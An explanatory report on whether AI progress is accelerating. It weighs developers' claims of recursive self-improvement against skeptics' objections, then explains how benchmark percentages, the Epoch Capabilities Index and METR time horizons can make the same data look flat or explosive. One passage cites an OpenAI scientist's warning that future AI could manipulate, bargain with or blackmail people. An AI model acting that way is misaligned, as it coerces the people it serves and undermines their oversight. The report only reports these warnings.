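# Is AI progress accelerating? The optimists' evidence and the skeptics' objections

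## What optimists and skeptics claim about the pace of AI

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the growth over time in what AI systems can do. Almost everyone agrees that there has been a great deal of it, but people disagree about whether it is getting faster. This became a public question in the autumn of 2026, when senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development, or soon would, and asked for limits on the pace. In this report, optimists are people who think the pace is rising, and skeptics are people who doubt it. The skeptics' reasons are not always consistent with one another.

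### How developers build and test a model

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these values by running the model on examples and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the results. Kumari (2026) reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes such systems as largely grown rather than designed. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now.

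Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Developers get more of it by buying more or better chips, or by running them for longer, so the amount they get depends largely on how much they spend.

Pre-training is the first, general stage of training. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and training adjusts it towards the true continuation. After an enormous number of these steps, the model has picked up grammar, facts and some skill at most things people write about. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model tries a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. They include most exercises in coding and mathematics. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, have learned largely through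 reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Researchers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can only include tasks that someone was able to write down and score, and much of the skeptics' case starts from that limitation.

### Level, rate and change of rate

People debating the pace of AI make three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI is capable, that it is improving fast, and that its improvement is accelerating. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

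In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) lists several achievements from 2026 that he takes as common ground for any serious discussion of AI. AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, and produced a computer-checked proof that appears to settle one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. These achievements are evidence of how capable AI has become, but on their own they don't show how fast it is improving.

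Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That is fast by any standard, but the claim would be equally true if progress had been slowing since the second year. It compares two points in time, which is enough to estimate an average speed. Detecting a change in speed requires at least three measurements on the same scale, and in practice many more, because scores are noisy.

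The word "exponential" causes most of the trouble here. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Take two imaginary measures of ability, read once a year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady series | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Doublings in the past year | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accelerating series | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
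| Doublings in the past year | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the steady series, the last year adds 16 units, more than the 15 added in all the earlier years combined. Anyone living through it would feel growth speeding up, even though the quantity simply doubles every year. In the other series, the yearly growth factor rises from two to four, so the doubling time drops from twelve months to six.

Steady exponential growth is L(t) = L₀ · 2^(t/d), where L₀ is the starting level and d is the doubling time. Taking base-two logarithms gives log₂ L(t) = log₂ L₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. In this dispute, acceleration means a rise in that slope, or equivalently a fall in d. Measured in raw units, even steady exponential growth accelerates, so a claim of acceleration has no definite meaning without a stated scale.

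### The optimists' argument

The modern form of the argument goes back to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology speeds up its own progress in two ways. Each stage of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so the rate of progress grows. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more resources, which raises the growth rate further. He held that any particular method eventually reaches its limits, but another then takes its place.

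His best evidence concerned computers. He plotted the speed per thousand constant dollars of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and the line bent upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Annual growth therefore rose from about 26% to 41% and then to 100%, which is acceleration in the strict sense because the doubling time shrank.

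Kurzweil's larger claim is much weaker. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. If each decade is credited with the rate reached at its end, the ten decades contribute 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of progress, for a total of 20,460. Using the rate at the start of each decade halves the total. Both totals depend on the doubling of "progress", but overall progress has no unit. Kurzweil measured it by the intervals between major shifts, such as the wheel or the World Wide Web, and someone has to choose which shifts to count. He also switches between plain exponential growth and growth whose rate itself grows, and later writers have done the same.

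The optimists of 2026 mostly rely on a narrower loop, now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Kurzweil credits the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design their successors without human help. The argument requires only that AI be good at AI research and that better AI be better at it, not that history follow a law.

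Amodei made the strongest public claim that this has started. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His earlier remark about four years of coding progress described a rate, whereas this claim is that the rate has changed. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

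The other two statements that people usually cite alongside Amodei's are more guarded than they look. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He was endorsing a policy, and one can want to slow AI progress because it is too fast, even if it isn't accelerating. Pachocki forecasts an acceleration, whereas Amodei says one is already happening. Kumari reported that Pachocki, in a post published on 6 September, strongly expected the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who goes through the post point by point in *An Alien Mind* (2026), reads him as expecting this within a few years, based on OpenAI's internal results.

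OpenAI did publish a figure of its own that week, saying that its AI agents now do three days of work for every one that its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). But the amount of work can triple while the models improve hardly any faster, if the agents do the less important jobs or if everyone is waiting for compute to run experiments.

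The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, gives a reason beyond past trends to expect the loop to be strong. Patel argues that AI has overtaken the best humans wherever people could check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice, as in programming contests and well-defined mathematics, and that results in AI research can be checked too. Once AI matches the best researchers, he argues, each automated researcher would do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a person, since it would work about ten times as fast and around the clock. The comparison between AI research and these other fields is the weak step in his argument, because a proof checker takes very little time or compute to run, whereas finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may take months and a great deal of compute.

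Many of the people who argue that AI progress is accelerating dread the conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of a widely read scenario called AI 2027, wrote in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Mother Jones quoted him alongside Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Cotra said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if development continues at its current pace, according to *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026). Kokotajlo and Cotra are optimists only in the sense that they expect progress to speed up, and they fear what follows. They also expect the dangers sooner than most people in their circle,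 who still think of them as a few years away rather than a few months.

### The skeptics' positions

Some skeptics think that progress is stalling, or that the method behind it is a dead end. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave this view its slogan in March 2022 with an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Deep learning is the family of methods behind all current frontier models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in a position paper the same year that larger language models would not be enough, and that a machine needs an internal model of how the world behaves. In September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". The symptoms, according to the Live Science opinion piece *We're not about to awaken an evil digital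 god*, are inconsistent reasoning, poor long-term planning, factual errors and unreliable performance outside the training data.

The claim that progress is stalling is separate from the claim that the method is a dead end. Measurement can refute the first, because it concerns the present rate of progress. The second concerns the limit of what the method can eventually achieve. Progress could happen at any speed, and even accelerate, before reaching that limit, so a given year's benchmark results can do little to refute the claim that the limit exists.

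Ramez Naam, a technology writer, holds that progress is fast but steady, and in September 2026 he argued in a guest post on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. Smith's summary lists four reasons: AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process; AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability should speed it up by less; further acceleration would take exponentially more compute and money; and there was no sign yet of an acceleration. Only the last reason is about the present pace. The other three explain why an acceleration would fade, and they could all be right even if AI progress is accelerating now. The last reason can also go out of date quickly. In November METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, while OpenAI, on a similar measure, found only a small increase among its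 own.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas take a position between Naam's and the optimists'. They accept that progress has accelerated, but add that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection. They can accept almost any rise in test scores, but they deny that it shows how work and society will change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates advances in AI methods from the building of useful products and from the adoption of those products by people and firms. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did for electricity, because it depends on habits, organisations and laws. Benchmarks also cover the part of a job that is easiest to test. Lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, so passing the exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's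 work.

### What a reasonable skeptic can deny

In November 2026, Williams, who sympathises with the skeptics, examined how far their case can go. He targeted three linked predictions: AI will automate most AI research within a few years, dramatically speeding up AI progress; this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability; and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. He pointed out that each prediction combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale.

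Williams argues that a responsible skeptic cannot deny that capabilities are advancing rapidly, dismiss current systems as fancy auto-complete, or insist that AI is unable to do things it already does or is clearly about to do. Such a skeptic also cannot confidently announce that deep learning is hitting a wall, or suppose that human abilities rest on something no machine could reproduce. This rules out much of what Marcus is famous for, as Williams plainly intends.

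A responsible skeptic can still argue that self-improvement may go more slowly than its proponents expect, that superintelligence may be patchier and weaker, and that the effects on society may be gradual. Williams starts from prior probability, arguing that the largest and fastest transformation in human history is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. He does not find any of the skeptical arguments he knows decisive, and he concludes that skeptics must take seriously the possibility that they are wrong when society makes its decisions.

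This division is sensible, but it does little to settle whether progress is accelerating. Being right about the direction means being right that AI will keep improving and take over more of its own development, and both could happen at a steady or even slowing pace. The argument from prior probability is strong against a century of technological progress in a decade, but very weak against a doubling time that falls from seven months to four, since growth rates in technology change quite often (Kurzweil's computers are an example). Williams himself cites measurements of a shortening doubling time without disputing them, so one can share his skepticism about superintelligence and still be optimistic about the present pace.

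### What each position predicts

The positions differ in what one should expect to see, and in what ought to embarrass their holders.

| Position | On tests of capability | Outside the tests | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace is rising (Amodei, Kokotajlo) | Doubling times shorten, or yearly gains on a fixed scale grow | Developers need less time for each equal step, and AI accounts for part of the saving | A constant slope, even as AI does more and more of the research |
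| Progress is stalling (Marcus) | Gains shrink although compute grows | The same failures recur in model after model | Continued gains, including on the tasks where models used to fail |
| Progress is fast but steady (Naam) | The slope stays constant | Each equal step needs more compute and money | An upward bend that appears on several independent scales |
| Tests show little about work (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Any pattern | Slow and uneven change in finished work, jobs and output | Real output that rises in step with test scores |

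The first and third positions both predict one new benchmark record after another, so a new record, which is what the news usually reports, doesn't favor either. They differ on the spacing between records, and a few months of data are rarely enough to measure that. If Amodei is right that the change dates from the summer of 2026, only a handful of new frontier models had come out by November on which to test his claim.

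Optimists usually claim both that the pace of progress has risen and that AI itself is the reason. But a developer that doubled its spending on compute might see faster progress without any help from AI. The optimists would then be wrong about the cause, even though the pace had risen, and the speed-up would last only as long as the developer could fund it.

Economic data, like test results, need careful interpretation. Smith observes on Noahpinion that firms tend to adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough, and that its contribution to productivity in that line of business then rises quickly before levelling off. Smooth progress in AI could therefore produce sudden jumps in productivity. Such a jump would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, but it would not show that AI progress had accelerated, nor would a year without one mean that progress had stopped.

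### What each side has at stake

The companies that report an acceleration also sell the technology. Anthropic went to the stock market on 19 November 2026, two weeks after METR's finding, at a valuation that Basu put above one trillion dollars. A claim that its models now help to build better models would appeal to buyers of its shares. Investors are also paying for the idea directly. A start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised 650 million US dollars, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

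Critics conclude that even warnings about AI's dangers are a form of advertising. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx urges readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that enthusiasts and prophets of doom both proclaim the power of AI, so a debate between them doesn't challenge the industry's assumptions.

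This objection has some merit, but it does not explain everything. Amodei is asking for speed limits that would bind his own company. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". Such statements are an unlikely way to attract investors. A critic can reply that rules for everyone tend to suit the firms already in front, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of this. Outsiders will find it hard to settle questions of motive. The more practical difficulty is that the laboratories hold the best evidence for a speed-up and decide what to release. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic withheld the most important data behind METR's finding as proprietary.

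Skeptics have interests too, though on a smaller scale. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that pursues his alternative to language models, and it will find customers and funding more easily if language models disappoint. Marcus has a reputation at stake, having spent years telling the public that deep learning is hitting a wall. Mother Jones, which covered the doubts about METR's evidence sympathetically, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

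## Choosing a scale on which to measure progress

Acceleration means a rising slope, so whether AI progress is accelerating depends on what the vertical axis measures. Debates about the pace of AI mostly use three scales: the percentage of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, and the length of the tasks a model can complete. The same models can seem to stall on the first scale, advance steadily on the second and rise steeply on the third, even when all the measurements are correct.

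### Percentage scores

Suppose a benchmark consists of many equally hard questions, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model gets half the questions right. In a hypothetical case, the difficulty is fixed at 0 and the best model's ability rises by one unit every year, from −3 to +3.

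| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Points gained in the past year | | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |
| Share of remaining errors removed | | 8% | 17% | 32% | 46% | 56% | 60% |

Progress in this example is steady by construction. In year 3, after gains of 7, 15 and 23 points, AI seems to be accelerating. By year 6, the gains have shrunk from 23 to 15 to 7, and it seems to be stalling. Someone who counts mistakes instead of correct answers would see acceleration throughout, because the share of remaining mistakes eliminated rises every year.

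In this example, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), recovers the true trend. The odds multiply by about 2.7 every year, so their logarithm rises by exactly 1. But this works only because the example stipulates the curve. For a real benchmark, nobody knows the curve in advance, and it depends on which questions the designers include. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off they face. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive within a narrow band of ability and detects almost no differences outside it. If the difficulties vary widely, the test covers a wider band, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level. Scores on a benchmark of the narrow kind will rise quickly from almost nothing to almost full marks, even if ability is rising slowly.

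Real scores show the same pattern. In *Interpreting ECI*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists many models' scores on several mathematics benchmarks. OTIS Mock AIME imitates a competition for strong American high-school students, and FrontierMath is much harder. The last column gives the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the second of the three scales.

| Model | Release | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
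|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 7% | 1% | 130 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 47% | 1% | 137 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 77% | 11% | 140 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84% | 10% | 144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 91% | 27% | 150 |

In the summer of 2024, the OTIS score rose by forty points while the FrontierMath score did not change. A year later, between o3 and GPT-5, the OTIS score rose by only seven points while the FrontierMath score nearly tripled. In either year, a skeptic and an optimist could each have picked a chart that supported their view. GSM8K, an easier benchmark of school word problems, could hardly have shown any of these gains, because GPT-4 had already scored 92% on it by March 2023.

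Even a large jump in the middle of the range is hard to interpret. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses FrontierMath as an example. The benchmark has 300 problems, so a jump of 20 points means 60 more correct answers. The model may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems all needed. Finding out which requires looking at the problems. The post concludes that such scores are good enough for ranking models loosely and for recording that AI can now do something it could not do before, but not for measuring the size of a gain.

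### Item response theory and the capabilities index

Examiners had this problem long before AI researchers did. They set a different exam every year, and some exams are harder than others, but they still want to compare the candidates. Their usual tool is item response theory, a statistical theory of test results in which an "item" is a single question. Its main assumption, as Livingston (2020) explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, is that a person's chance of answering an item correctly depends on only one characteristic of that person, called ability.

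In the simplest version, items differ only in difficulty, and the formula is the one in the example above. The next version adds discrimination, which is how sharply an item separates people just above a given ability from people just below it. Discrimination, a, multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty, so P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty))). With a = 1, a person one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly. With a = 3, the chance is 95%, and the S-curve is a third as wide. A third version allows for lucky guesses. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies the theory to AI systems and points out that the guessing term makes no sense for tasks such as video games, where a player who acts at random scores close to zero.

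A computer has to estimate ability, difficulty and discrimination together from the record of who got which items right, because none of them can be observed directly. Livingston explains that this is possible even if no one has taken every item. If one group took items 1 to 20 and another took items 1 to 10 and 21 to 30, the ten shared items make it possible to put all thirty on the same scale.

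Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to AI models by treating each benchmark as a single item. Their formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which plays the part of discrimination. A slope is steep if the tasks in the benchmark are all about equally hard.

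A calculation with Epoch's scores shows how the linking works. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. If both slopes were 1, GPT-4 would be ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.4 units above the difficulty of GSM8K and 4.6 units below that of OTIS, so the two benchmarks would be 7 units apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no GSM8K score in the data, but it scored 7% on OTIS. That puts it 2.6 units below OTIS, and therefore 4.4 units above GSM8K and 2 units above GPT-4. It would be expected to score about 99% on GSM8K. This link is fragile because it depends on GPT-4's score of 1% on OTIS. A score of 2% would have changed the distance between the benchmarks, and between the two models, by 0.7 units. The real fit therefore uses every overlap at once.

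Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of all possible pairs. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then had a computer adjust these numbers until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. Because the fit used neither dates nor training compute, a straight-line rise in the resulting capabilities over time would be a finding, not an assumption of the method.

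The formula's predictions stay the same if one doubles every capability and difficulty and halves every slope, or if one adds the same constant to every capability and difficulty. The scale's unit and zero can therefore be chosen freely. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.6. Epoch AI, which publishes and updates the index, rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean that it is 15% more capable.

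The choice of unit and zero can't create or hide an acceleration. If a line is twice as steep after 2024 as before, it stays twice as steep in any unit and from any zero, just as a warming trend does when one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The shape of the curve relating capability to benchmark scores, however, can affect whether progress appears to accelerate. On a logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% requires nearly five times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the two gains count the same. It fitted the data about equally well, explaining 87% of the variation in scores, against 86% for the logistic curve. Epoch AI's statement that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150 therefore depends on a choice of curve that the data do not settle. This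 choice probably has a limited effect in practice, because the two curves differ most near the ends, and a model close to the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of a harder one.

The fit also has more ordinary weaknesses. Livingston reports that most experts would want at least 250 responses per item to estimate both difficulty and discrimination, whereas Ho and colleagues had about 35 scores per benchmark. The comparison is a little unfair because a benchmark score averages many questions and is steadier than one pupil's answer. But the newest benchmarks have few scores outside the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates their difficulty. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the index without adding any information. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks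 at random a hundred times, the yearly rise of the best models stayed mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with their main estimate of 0.55. This is reassuring about the average pace, but less so about small changes in it.

Using a single index also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability. Claude models do better than their index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which asks for the location of a photograph. Google's Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. The *ADELE technical blog*, by a team that prefers to define a set of separate abilities in advance, argues that it is inconsistent to reduce language models to one to three underlying capabilities while also calling their abilities jagged. A single index can also distort estimates of the pace of progress, because a model strong in one popular field can raise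 the index when the benchmarks shift towards that field.

### The time horizon

The third scale measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes human experts. METR has experts do a set of tasks and records their times. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how the original study combined three collections of tasks to cover a wide enough range. The shortest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours.

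Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. With t for the time a person needs and h for the model's horizon, the curve is

P(success) = σ(a (ln h − ln t))

This is item response theory again, except that human time now fixes the difficulty of each task. The formula is easier to read as odds of success, which are (h/t)^a. If a = 1 and the horizon h is one hour, the odds on a one-hour task are even, so the model succeeds half the time, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. On a half-hour task the odds are two to one, a 67% chance of success. On a fifteen-minute task they are four to one, an 80% chance, so this model's 80% horizon is fifteen minutes.

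More generally, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/a). If a is 0.5, success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer, and a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of less than four minutes. As long as a stays the same from model to model, both horizons grow at the same rate, and the stricter standard only shifts the line down. If newer models have steeper curves, the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% one, so two people can quote different rates of progress from the same experiment. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works.

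METR's charts usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height. The original study put GPT-2, from 2019, at about two seconds, GPT-4 at about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about fifty minutes. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres tall, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top, GPT-4 would be one centimetre from the bottom and GPT-2 less than a tenth of a millimetre, so the early history would look almost flat. The logarithmic axis shows about seven doublings from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and about three more to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

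On that axis a change of pace shows up as a bend. If the horizon doubles every d months, it multiplies by 2^(12/d) in a year:

| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in one year | One hour becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | about 11 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 8 times | 64 hours |

METR's researchers have reported doubling times near both figures, for different periods.

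### Why a straight line and an explosion can be the same data

Charts of the ECI show a nearly straight climb, while charts of the time horizon in hours curve steeply upward. Yet Ho and colleagues found that, for models measured on both scales, a simple formula, horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58), accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In this formula, adding a fixed amount to a model's capability, C, multiplies its horizon by a fixed factor, and a gain of 0.19 units doubles it. When Epoch AI launched the index, it put a doubling at roughly 5 points on the published scale.

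A steady rise in the ECI and steady exponential growth in the horizon are therefore nearly the same claim. Someone who uses a chart of the first to argue that progress is calm, or a chart of the second to argue that it is exploding, is relying only on the choice of axis. The two sides really disagree only if the index bends upwards or, equivalently, if the horizon's doubling time falls.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks the logarithm of a model's time horizon is closer to what people mean by ability than the horizon itself. He cites 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability, this one update, a gain of 426 minutes, would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain is about 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.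 The time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a tenfold difference in time may reflect a modest difference in skill. But Lewis regards the choice of scale as a matter of interpretation, and hours may well be the right unit for someone who wants to know how much working time a model could save.

### The objection that capability has no natural unit

Lewis's larger claim is that no axis is right. To say that progress has sped up, one needs a scale on which each unit is always the same amount of improvement. Running speed has such a scale, but mathematical ability doesn't. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better than one who gets four, but nobody would say 50% better. He argues that all existing measures of AI distort capability, and that the same improvement may raise a score more in one part of the scale than in another.

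The argument can be put precisely. Let s(t) be a measured score at time t, and suppose that true capability is f(s), where f always rises but has an unknown shape. Rankings are safe, since a higher score still means higher capability. The change in pace, however, is

d²f/dt² = f′(s) · s″ + f″(s) · (s′)²

If the score rises in a straight line, s″ is zero and only the second term remains. Its sign depends entirely on the shape of f, so growth in true capability could be speeding up or slowing down, and we can't determine which by collecting more data on s.

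Lewis argues that the ECI and the time horizon may share a fault, so if both start rising faster at about the same date, that may be weaker evidence of acceleration than agreement between independent measures would be. The fault would arise because people design benchmarks in response to the models they have. A test that every model passes or every model fails can't tell them apart, so designers aim at the current frontier. Since 2024 they have produced many benchmarks for coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. An index that includes these benchmarks favours the strengths of the new models. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, which is what he would expect if this had happened.

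He suspects a similar seam in METR's tasks, where the very short ones give way to longer ones. A long task has many steps, so a small improvement on each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a twenty-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time completes it 67% of the time. Steady progress could therefore look slow while models were working through the short tasks and fast once they reached the long ones. METR's series moves from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time of its apparent speed-up.

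*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues more generally that benchmarks can share faults, so twenty that show the same trend may provide about as much evidence as three independent observations.

Item response theory is meant to correct for differences in discrimination by estimating a slope for each benchmark. The correction works only if all the benchmarks share one basic curve, stretched or shifted, and there is no strong reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should. This could distort the index, but the distortion has not been demonstrated. Lewis calls his own evidence far from conclusive, and he expects the index's broad upward trend to survive a change of curve. The objection does invalidate statements such as "twice as capable" or "halfway to human level". It doesn't rule out a real bend in a trend, but it offers a competing explanation that people can test.

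### What a bend is worth without a natural unit

Epoch AI concedes part of the objection in its notes on the index, where it calls the absolute slope meaningless and warns that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the ECI. But it maintains that a change in the slope still indicates faster or slower progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a practical standard for judging such claims. Epoch fitted several curves, some with constant growth and some with accelerating growth, to the early part of each series, then checked which best predicted the later part.

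This makes the question narrower and easier to answer. Suppose an employer or a government wants to know when AI will be able to do METR-style tasks that take a person a week. It needs a good forecast of the time horizon, but it doesn't have to decide whether the horizon is proportional to some deeper capability. If a line with a bend in 2024 predicts later measurements better than a straight one, a forecast that ignores the bend will give too late a date for week-long tasks. That remains true even if Lewis is right about the seam, provided the models have already passed it and the tasks ahead resemble the ones they are working on now. But if the seam caused the bend, the bend is weaker evidence that AI research has sped up, and there is less reason to expect another like it.

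Smaller models, and models from developers who are a year behind, can also help distinguish the two explanations, because they reach the same levels of the scale later. If the scale is at fault, their measured progress should speed up when they reach the level where the fault lies, whatever the date. If the whole industry sped up in 2024, their progress should speed up in 2024, whatever level they had reached. Developers copy one another, which would make the two patterns harder to tell apart, but the comparison doesn't require a natural unit of capability.

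A long series on a single unchanged benchmark would also help, because it wouldn't require joining results from different benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, comes close, and Epoch found no acceleration there, although it did on the ECI and the time horizon. Lewis cites this as support for his view. Epoch suggests the reason may instead be that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It adds that there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models. With so little early data, the result is weak evidence for either side.

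### Checks to make on any chart

Most misleading charts of AI progress use accurate numbers, so checking the source is not enough. These checks take a few minutes each.

1. Redraw the chart on another axis. Percentages can be converted to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and horizons to doublings. If the plateau or the take-off disappears, the data do not establish a change of pace.
2. See where on the scale the change occurs. Below about 10% and above about 90%, a percentage score hardly responds to ability. Multiple-choice tests with four options start at 25%, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.
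3. Find out whether the scale changed along the way. METR revises its set of tasks, and Epoch AI adds benchmarks to the ECI, which now combines 41 of them. Because Epoch refits the index as a whole, a model's value can shift although nobody has tested it again. Points copied from charts of different dates don't belong on one line.
4. Ask which models are on the chart. Some charts show only models that set a record on release, and others show every major release. A curve fitted to one point per release gives the most weight to the busiest months, so Epoch also fits its curves to daily values filled in between releases.
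5. Look at what the newest models can do that the earlier ones could not. A jump that comes from a single type of problem is weak evidence of a general change.
6. Before counting a second chart as confirmation, check whether it uses the same tasks or the same kinds of tasks. For a bend in the index, a useful variation is to refit it using only benchmarks that are older than the models, since designers could not have tailored those to them.

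## Testing whether capability index scores rise faster than before

The ECI is the longest record of general capability on a single scale for publicly available models. Epoch has tested several times whether the best scores began to rise faster, with more data and different methods each time. Its tests consistently show one speed-up, in 2024, followed by about two years of steady climbing. Whether another began in the autumn of 2026 depends on very few models.

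### The break of April 2024

In its first test, Epoch AI started with 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had the highest score on the day they came out. It fitted a line with a single bend to those 17 scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The squared errors were smallest with the bend at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

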